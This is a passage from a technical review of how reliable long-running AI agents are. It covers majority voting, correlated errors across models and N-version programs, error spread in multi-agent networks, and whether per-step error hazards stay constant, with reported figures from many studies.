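Fortuna and Bertalanič tested larger votes, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 samples at a temperature of 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems, but a plurality vote of five was right on only 34.1%. Across their question-answering tests, the prediction that votes converge on the most common answer matched the results to within 0.5 percentage points on average.

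Numerical estimates behaved similarly. On order-of-magnitude problems, errors shared by all of a model's samples accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging the samples reduced the error by only about 6%.

These experiments asked for the final answer first and a brief explanation afterwards, so most of the models couldn't reason before answering. That suppresses the random variation between samples that voting needs, and probably makes voting look less useful than it is. It also left a lot of room for reasoning to improve accuracy. Giving a single agent five times as many tokens raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 12.4 percentage points, while four additional voters added nothing. According to Anchan and Sen, at equal budgets, a sufficiently large number of parallel samples beats one longer attempt if the error floor from shared failures is lower than the error that remains when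 one agent has unlimited reasoning.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tests self-consistency, which means sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common answer. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

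Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting pushes the accuracy on each question toward 0 or 1. If 20% of samples are right and 60% agree on one wrong answer, a vote of 64 samples is almost never right. On most questions these models lost a small chance of being right, but on a minority they gained a lot. The largest gains were 66 and 70 percentage points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46.

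The size of the majority was a poor predictor of whether its answer was correct. Among the questions with the strongest agreement, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did better on questions where its samples disagreed. Both models are small, and the questions were very hard for them. A stronger model's most common answer would be correct on more questions, but voting would still not correct the others.

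A larger model showed the same pattern on another task. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model to predict how respondents to American election surveys had voted. The predictions were right for about 85% of individuals, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer did not reduce those errors, because the models made them consistently.

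### How much of the error varies

The best evidence in favour of voting comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much of a model's error repeats in every sample (bias) and how much varies between samples (variance). Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, but the same division separates the error that voting could reduce, which is the variance, from the error it can't.

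Their measure for software tasks is the easiest to connect with ρ. Each attempt at a task either passes or fails every unit test. If an attempt fails a given test with probability q, its expected squared error on that test is q, which splits into

q² + q(1 − q).

The repeated part, q², is also the probability that two attempts both fail the test. Averaged over many tests, the varying part is a fraction (1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the error, so when that fraction is high, the correlation ρ is low.

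Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the share of error that varied between samples grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared samples of the same question. Samples with more reasoning than the median for that question had a clearly higher varying share than the rest, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Combining several samples lowered the varying share, as expected if a vote removes variance and leaves bias.

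This result may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Li and Hai's models returned a single approval or rejection, and most of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models had to answer before explaining. Long reasoning gives samples more opportunities to diverge by chance. Earlier work that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite also found gains from sampling and voting on mathematics and knowledge questions, though the gains could level off or reverse with more samples. MAKER's samples also reasoned step by step, and its preliminary version for multiplication became more accurate with more votes.

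A vote can fail even when the varying share is large. Models A and B above both have a varying share of 60%, yet voting with unlimited samples removes all of A's errors and none of B's. Hägele and colleagues measured how much the outcomes vary, but a vote depends on whether the most common outcome is right. So their finding that the varying share stayed constant or grew in larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions doesn't show that voting would work on those questions. Calculating the varying share also requires a known correct answer, which many real tasks lack.

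### Shared errors in the million-step run

Before MAKER's full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. They report that no step had an error in both runs, and concluded that the errors appeared decorrelated enough for their cost estimates to be useful.

With an error rate of 0.22%, each run should contain about 22 errors. If errors are independent, the expected number of steps that fail in both runs is

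10,000 × 0.0022² ≈ 0.05,

so a test of this size would find no overlap 95% of the time. The result does rule out strong dependence. If each error had an even chance of recurring, about 11 steps would have failed twice, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million. Mild dependence is another matter. If 5% of errors recurred, the test would still find no overlap about a third of the time. Only recurrence rates above roughly 13% are hard to reconcile with the result, and independence predicts a rate of 0.22%. The test therefore leaves room for errors to recur almost sixty times as often as independence allows.

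The full run showed some dependence between samples. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Assuming the same error rate on every step, they expected at most one or two such steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when they allowed long answers, especially with the program that repaired badly formatted answers. Red flags reduced this number but hardly changed the average error rate, so their main benefit was removing some shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few steps had much higher error rates than the others "for no apparent reason".

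Two wrong samples on the same step don't by themselves lose a vote when an answer needs a lead of three. The danger comes from steps with a very high error rate. In the worst case, where all wrong samples agree, the wrong answer wins about 0.14% of the time at a step with a 10% error rate, 7% of the time at 30%, and 23% of the time at 40%. A handful of steps near 40% would probably have ruined the run while barely changing the average error rate.

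Step 10,241, which took 18 votes, was such a step. The previous move had placed disk 1 on the first peg, so the only legal move was disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In two of the wrong samples that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model made the same mistake of reading the third peg's list from the wrong end. It took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and concluded that disk 13 could move onto it from the second peg.

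However, the two wrong samples chose the same move but wrote different resulting positions. One put disk 13 at the start of the third peg's list and the other put it at the end. MAKER counts a move and the resulting position as a single answer, so the votes for that wrong move went to two different candidates. Both positions passed the format check because no disk was missing or repeated.

If those two answers and the correct one received all 18 votes, the correct answer must have had 8, 9 or 10 of them when it reached its lead of three. About half the samples on this step were therefore wrong, compared with roughly one in 500 on an average step. If the wrong samples had all agreed on where to write disk 13, the correct answer would have led by at most two votes, and voting would have continued. Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples after the decision and found that the correct answer's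 lead kept growing, so the model probably gives it more often than any other answer on this step.

A calibration on 10,000 steps was unlikely to reveal this problem. A random selection of that size has about a 1% chance of including any particular one of the million steps, and even then a single correct sample would have made the step look easy. Requiring a larger lead would have made step 10,241 safer, because its most common answer was right. But on a step where the misreading was more common than the correct reading, it would have made the wrong move almost certain to win.

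## Do different models, prompts or designs make errors independent?

Majority voting over repeated samples can't correct a mistake that one model makes most of the time, but a different model might not make that mistake. *N-version programming*, an idea from 1978, applies the same reasoning to ordinary software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the outputs while the programs run. Every team will leave some bugs, but if the bugs differ, most of the programs will still be right on any given input. Writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method rarely spread beyond safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs cheap enough that people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

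### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, computed 241 yes-or-no results and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

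Six of the programs never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of the tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the million tests, including two on which eight failed. With independent failures, we would expect less than one test on which three or more failed.

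Voting would still have helped. Based on the counts, if three programs were picked at random, at least two would fail on about 37 tests per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but independent failures would have given a more than 600-fold improvement. A majority vote of all 27 programs would have been right on every test, since no more than eight ever failed on the same one.

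About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Programs that shared a misconception didn't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when numbers have limited precision, but this fault made two or more programs fail on the same test only eight times.

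Writing the programs at different universities did not prevent shared faults. All the common faults involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, whereas independent failures would have coincided on about two. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment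 can establish that versions are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures are too rare to count. The same difficulty applies to guaranteeing an agent's reliability over a million steps.

### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can produce correlated failures. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all potential programmers whose program would fail on x. Programmers chosen at random then behave like repeated samples from one model, and two of them fail on the same input with probability

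p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate. Programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under some conditions and 60% under others. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, although each lands tails half the time and the tosses don't influence each other.

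In one of their numerical examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Five versions then reduce the failure rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough under independence. Adding versions can reach that rate because no input in this example makes a majority of programs fail. Inputs that did would create an error floor. In the anti-missile experiment, the hardest test made eight of 27 programs fail, or 30%, so a large enough vote could correct every error.

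Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the versions come from deliberately different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and versions from methods A and B fail together with probability

p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance between two methods' failure probabilities can be negative. Suppose one method fails only on very long inputs and the other only on very short ones, each on 1% of inputs. The two never fail together, whereas independent failures would coincide about once in 10,000 inputs. Littlewood and Miller show that diverse methods lower the probability of joint failure, and that versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. For votes that need two out of three, however, they found no simple rule for allocating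 methods to versions, except under constraints that nobody can verify in practice.

Whether a second language model counts as a different method depends on how far its hard inputs overlap with those of the first.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions).

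Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree 33% of the time. When both were wrong, the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the random rate to 12.7%, but the average pair agreed on 42.3%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would probably attract people answering independently too. Whatever the cause, this agreement makes a vote less reliable.

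Picking models from different companies made little difference to how often they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a regression, two models from the same company did so only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the regression predicts 74% agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though they have no publicly stated relationship.

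Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms chose applicants at random. The 20% figure overstates the shared error, because some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should reject. But as models were added, unanimous rejections still fell more slowly than the geometric decline that the threshold theorems require of joint failures.

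Agreement on shared errors doesn't reveal how often two models err on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that takes account of both. They call it CAPA, and define it as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, right or wrong, if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but made errors independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them if they were independent. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. A κ of 0 means no more agreement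 than independence predicts.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both question sets, κ rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis in the same paper suggests that switching architectures may not be enough to restore diversity.

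Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions and among models available by early 2025. More accurate models still make fewer mistakes in total, including fewer shared ones, but voting among them removes a smaller proportion of their mistakes.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, which comes from pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, it will be high whenever only one or two models miss a question.

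The vote itself is easier to interpret:

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy | about 98% |
| At least one of the 15 models is right | 98.4% |
| At least one of 15 random guessers is right | 98.7% |

Majority voting did worse than the best model but beat 11 of the 15, and a user who didn't know which model was best would gain almost ten points by voting instead of picking one at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help, because the models fail together, is therefore correct when the comparison is with the best model. The vote also counted the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, equally with the strongest. Shared errors and weak voters both held the vote below 90.5%,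 so its loss to the best model doesn't show how much each contributed. The gap between 84.3% and 98% is better evidence of shared error, since both figures assume the same average accuracy.

They also take the 98.4% as a sign that the models collectively know the answers and that no unsupervised voting rule can recover them. The last row of the table undermines the first claim, since 15 guessers who know no law would do as well by this measure. The second claim is too broad because they tested only one such rule, an equally weighted vote.

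Many of the hardest questions were hard for reasons that no choice of model could remove. Two of the ten hardest concerned a 2014 administrative resolution whose text the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling, which was later than the models' training data. The models also tended to miss questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above". One question had an option misprinted as "thirty percent (10%)", and 14 of the 15 models got that question wrong.

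### Measured gains from mixing

Rephrasing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it can help only with errors that come from the wording. At MAKER's step 10,241, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end. Reversing the list in some samples' prompts might have stopped the samples from all misreading it the same way, but the million-step run didn't test this. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that code from a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the temperature didn't fix this. Wu and others measured the variety of the code, not the accuracy of a vote, but their result suggests that 27 programs from one model would probably have more in common than 27 programs by students.

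Mixing models helps modestly. In Li and Hai's 28-model study, switching from repeated samples of one model to open-weight models from different families reduced the correlation between errors enough to lower the error floor by about a quarter, at a 20% error rate. The remaining correlation was more than four times what the Six Sigma Agent's designers assumed for models from different companies.

Mixing models can also lower accuracy, because the additional voters are often worse than the best one. Suppose three models vote and the best model's answer stands if all three disagree. The vote beats the best model alone only if the two weaker models agree on the right answer when the best model is wrong more often than they agree on a wrong answer when it is right. A designer can count both cases on a few hundred questions with known answers. These counts are more informative than knowing which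 companies made the models, since the choice of company had little effect on agreement in Kim and colleagues' data.

Using different tools or methods has the strongest theoretical case for making errors independent, but it has been measured the least. One voter might work out a total by reasoning and another by writing and running a program, and their hard cases could differ in the way that Littlewood and Miller describe. Tools can also remove a common cause of error. If the models had been able to look up the missing resolution, all 15 would have had a chance at the two questions about it. Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding answers in authoritative legal sources, but they didn't estimate the gain because their benchmark deliberately excluded retrieval. Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware, where engineers look for common causes of failure and change the design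 to remove them, rather than relying on separate teams to differ by chance.

Comparing two versions can be useful even without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. An agent could stop and ask for help when two different models disagree, if stopping is safe. Mistakes that both models make in the same way would go undetected.

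### When the voters talk to each other

In all these arrangements the voters work separately. Many agent systems instead let models exchange messages before they settle on an answer. Communication can help, since one agent may have found evidence that the others missed, but it can also spread one agent's random error to the others.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model this process as an epidemic. An agent that receives a false claim either rejects it or adopts it and passes it on. If every agent has k neighbours, the average number of further agents that each adopter converts early in the outbreak is

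R = qτk,

where τ is the exposure that passes along each link and q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim. When R is above 1, the error tends to spread. More links make the agents' answers more reliable, because each agent can compare more opinions, but they also raise R.

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. With τ at 0.12 and q at 1/3, R is 0.64 at 16 links per agent and 1.20 at 30. In simulations, the share of runs in which at least seven agents adopted the error rose from 4.6% to 19.6%. If q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, and no network satisfies both requirements. The conflict depends on each link carrying a fixed exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra links don't change R. The accuracy calculation also assumes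 that the agents' opinions are independent, so extra links would probably help real models less.

Niu and colleagues then tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented problems with two possible answers, and tracked how a false claim spread from one agent to the others. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five, which is one third of the exposed neighbours each time. They let the discussion run to the end on 12 of the problems, and the average share of the other agents that ended up with the error was 20% with two neighbours, 33% with four and 33% with five. These are small samples from one model, but they show how much protection a vote can lose when errors spread between agents.

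Suppose one of six agents is wrong. If they vote separately, the correct answer wins 5–1. If the wrong agent first sends its claim to the other five, and each adopts it with probability 1/3 independently of the others, the wrong answer wins 21% of the time and ties 33% of the time. If the five instead adopt the claim together, because the same claims convince all of them, the wrong answer wins a third of the time.

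Discussion can also correct errors when a well-informed minority persuades the rest. Earlier experiments that Niu and colleagues cite found that debate between models doesn't consistently beat simple voting, and that moderately sparse networks of agents can suppress errors while passing on useful information. Collecting all the agents' answers before they exchange messages preserves the benefit of separate voting on that step, but if the vote is wrong, every agent starts the next step from the same mistake.

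## Does the error rate stay the same as a run goes on?

A wrong answer that wins a vote becomes the input to the next step. Whether it makes later steps more error-prone is a question about the *hazard*, the probability of an error at a given step, given what has happened so far in the run. Let λₜ be the hazard at step t when all earlier steps were right. The probability that a run of s steps contains no error is then

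(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λₛ).

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this product is exact no matter how strongly the steps depend on one another. The familiar rule for compounding errors, (1 − e)^s, is the special case in which the hazard is e at every step.

Testing runs of a single length can't show whether the hazard is constant. With a hazard of 0.1% at every step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. If the hazard instead climbs steadily from zero to 0.2% over those steps, the success rate is about the same. Over 2,000 steps, however, the success rate is about 13.5% with the constant hazard and 1.8% with a hazard that keeps climbing at the same rate.

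A threshold theorem allows the error rate to change during a run, as long as the chance of an error at the next step stays below a fixed bound, ε, after every possible history. That includes histories with errors in them, since a fault-tolerant machine is designed to keep running while it corrects errors. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee such a bound, because the rate can still be much higher after a mistake.

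### Errors come in clusters

Agents err far more often after a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, and TerminalBench, where they do command-line tasks. The runs averaged about 30 steps and came from many models, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

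A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For the remaining steps, the researchers checked and standardised labels from existing datasets.

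| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If each step depended only on the one before, these rates would produce an overall error rate of 4.8% in software work and 11.2% in computer use. An upper bound on the error rate that holds whatever happened earlier in the run would have to be at least 40.4% for software work and 58.1% for computer use. Because 58.1% is above one half, drawing more samples after a mistake in computer use would make another mistake more likely if wrong samples tend to agree.

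The contrast doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a wrong step is also a sign that the task is hard or the agent weak. Suppose that 95% of runs have an error rate of 2% at every step, the other 5% have an error rate of 60%, and no step influences any other. Across all runs, the error rate would still be 3.2% after a correct step and 37.5% after a wrong one, close to the figures for software work.

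Further evidence suggests that mistakes cause other mistakes. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to sort errors into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. A second model's labels agreed only moderately with the first's (kappa = 0.64).

The stronger evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared repeated runs of the same task in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played 134 games about four times each, with a limit of 50 steps. The simulator's expert planner can work out how many steps remain from any position, and a step counted as correct if it didn't increase that number.

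When runs were compared only with others of the same game, the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier error was weak, at 0.035. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.021, which was indistinguishable from zero. With a stricter label that required progress toward the goal, the correlations rose to 0.395 and 0.265. The strength of the effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error.

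When errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs stay error-free, which helps an agent that doesn't use voting. Multiplying Qwen's average accuracies over the first 20 steps gives a 49.0% chance of no error, but 62.2% of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the figures are 13.9% and 27.4%. Putting an average error rate into (1 − e)^s therefore underestimates the chance of a perfect run and doesn't show how badly the other runs go.

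### Does accuracy fall late in a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports that, across longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task: updating account balances, tracking a variable through a series of changes, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links with one tool call per link. A simulator checks every answer.

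Mittal takes this as evidence of a rising hazard, but the figures include steps that follow an error. If an agent records a wrong balance and never corrects it, later steps that use the balance will be wrong too. Accuracy would then decline through the run even if agents that had not yet made an error always erred at the same rate. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error, which makes this explanation plausible.

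The task with hidden links provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every chain of four links and 87% of chains of eight. A constant hazard would predict success on about 76% (87% squared) of chains of sixteen, but it succeeded on 13%. Llama-3.3-70B went from 67% at eight links to none at sixteen, where a constant hazard predicts 45%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 15 runs per model at each length, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On this task, doubling the length reduced success by more than the added opportunities to fail would explain.

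Over the whole study, a constant error rate per step nevertheless fit the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden collapse in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This comparison covered only three curves, so it doesn't rule out smaller changes in the error rate during a run.

Mittal also projects success rates of 42% for tasks of 8 steps and 24% for tasks of 100 steps, from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%. The projections probably average models with very different reliabilities, in which case the best models account for nearly all the successes on long tasks. Such an average falls much more slowly than a typical model's success rate, so it is a poor guide to how one agent's hazard changes during a run.

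### Evidence that mistakes don't always spread

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics problems or trivia, in one conversation or in separate ones. Of these four conditions, they found a correlation between errors only when the model answered mathematics problems in a shared conversation (0.089, 95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.159). They didn't adjust for having run four tests.

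The questions did not depend on one another, so the experiment isolates the effect of sharing a conversation, which was small. In ALFWorld, an agent's actions determine the situation it faces next, so errors can spread more directly. The correlations there were larger under the stricter label but smaller under the basic one, so the comparison is only weak evidence that errors spread mainly through the effects of an agent's actions on the task.

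Agents also repair many of their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, counting a step as wrong only if all three annotators judged it wrong and each cited evidence. One error in each run had already been identified as the cause of the failure. Of the other 331 errors, agents later repaired 61.9%, 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm. The annotators' agreement on what became of an error was low (kappa = 0.378).

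Leaving out the critical errors makes repair look more common. If none of the 50 critical errors was repaired, the repair rate for all 381 errors is about 54%. Excluding successful runs has the opposite effect, since agents presumably repaired more of their errors in those runs.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report a much worse result from 95 failed runs. A language model traced each failure to its earliest cause, which typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the remaining cases, the agents' responses never removed the mistake.

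That last result is almost inevitable because Wang and colleagues selected failed runs and looked for the error that caused each failure, and a repaired error wouldn't normally have caused one. Qi and colleagues measured what happened to the other errors, so the two results are compatible. Neither group reports how likely an agent is to recover from a new mistake.

Rahman and colleagues come closer to measuring that chance, because their sample includes successful runs. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software engineering agents often overlooked their mistakes, but failing tests and error messages exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. These rates leave out the roughly 43% of failed runs in which no single mistake was decisive.

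After its first error in ALFWorld, Qwen got back to a position as close to the goal as before the error in 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 10%. The step limit and further errors probably both contributed to the difference.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known argument for a constant hazard comes from measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and records which tasks a model completes. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

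Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in human time. Its success rate would then decline like a radioactive sample. An agent with a half-life of h minutes would complete a task of t minutes with probability

2^(−t/h).

If the error rate is constant, the half-life is the 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should then be 0.322 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord judged this close enough, given the noise, and presented the model as a rough description of one set of tasks.

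The half-life rule does worse on the later model Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon on the original tasks at 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. Under the rule, the model should have failed about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but it failed 20%. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1.

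The model fails more short tasks and fewer long ones than a constant hazard predicts. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this doesn't imply the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao quotes Ord, who drew that conclusion in 2026 and gave up the constant half-life.

Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose that on 40% of tasks an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes, and on the other 60% a half-life of 18 hours. The hazard never changes within any task. The success rate over all tasks is

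0.4 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/1080),

where t is in minutes. The resulting 50% horizon is about 286 minutes and the 80% horizon about 28, almost exactly the values for Opus 4.5. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, so the longest tasks that it completes are nearly all easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Zhao's more general result concerns the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results against the logarithm of task length. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise throughout. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about 0.09, so we can't tell from its two horizons whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

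Repeated runs of the same task help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2t with the same hazard. This also holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks, if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the average hazard rises within a task, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at some length shorter than 2t. If it falls, the matching length is longer than 2t.

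Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's first data release, the test suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

The result could also arise because human time is a loose guide to difficulty. If a model nearly always solves some tasks of a given length and nearly always fails others, two runs on the same task will usually agree, and the test will indicate a rising hazard whatever happens inside the runs. Another analysis that Zhao cites found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao's interpretation also assumes that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one, which METR's data can't test.

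METR's results show whether a run succeeded but not the steps at which it went wrong, so they neither confirm nor rule out a constant error rate.

### Why recovery decides long runs

Even a perfect half-life curve wouldn't show that an agent's steps fail independently, because a simple model in which errors depend strongly on history produces nearly the same curve.

Suppose that a run is always in one of three states. It is *clean* if everything the agent relies on is correct, *contaminated* if the agent relies on a mistake it could still fix, and *failed* if the damage can't be repaired. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that would count as failed, in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment.

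At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability f, and otherwise stays contaminated. If c and d are the probabilities that the run is clean and contaminated, then after one more step they are

c' = (1 − a)c + rd

d' = ac + (1 − r − f)d.

Each contamination ends in repair with probability r/(r + f) and in failure with probability f/(r + f). If contaminations are rare, the run fails at a rate of about a × f/(r + f) per step.

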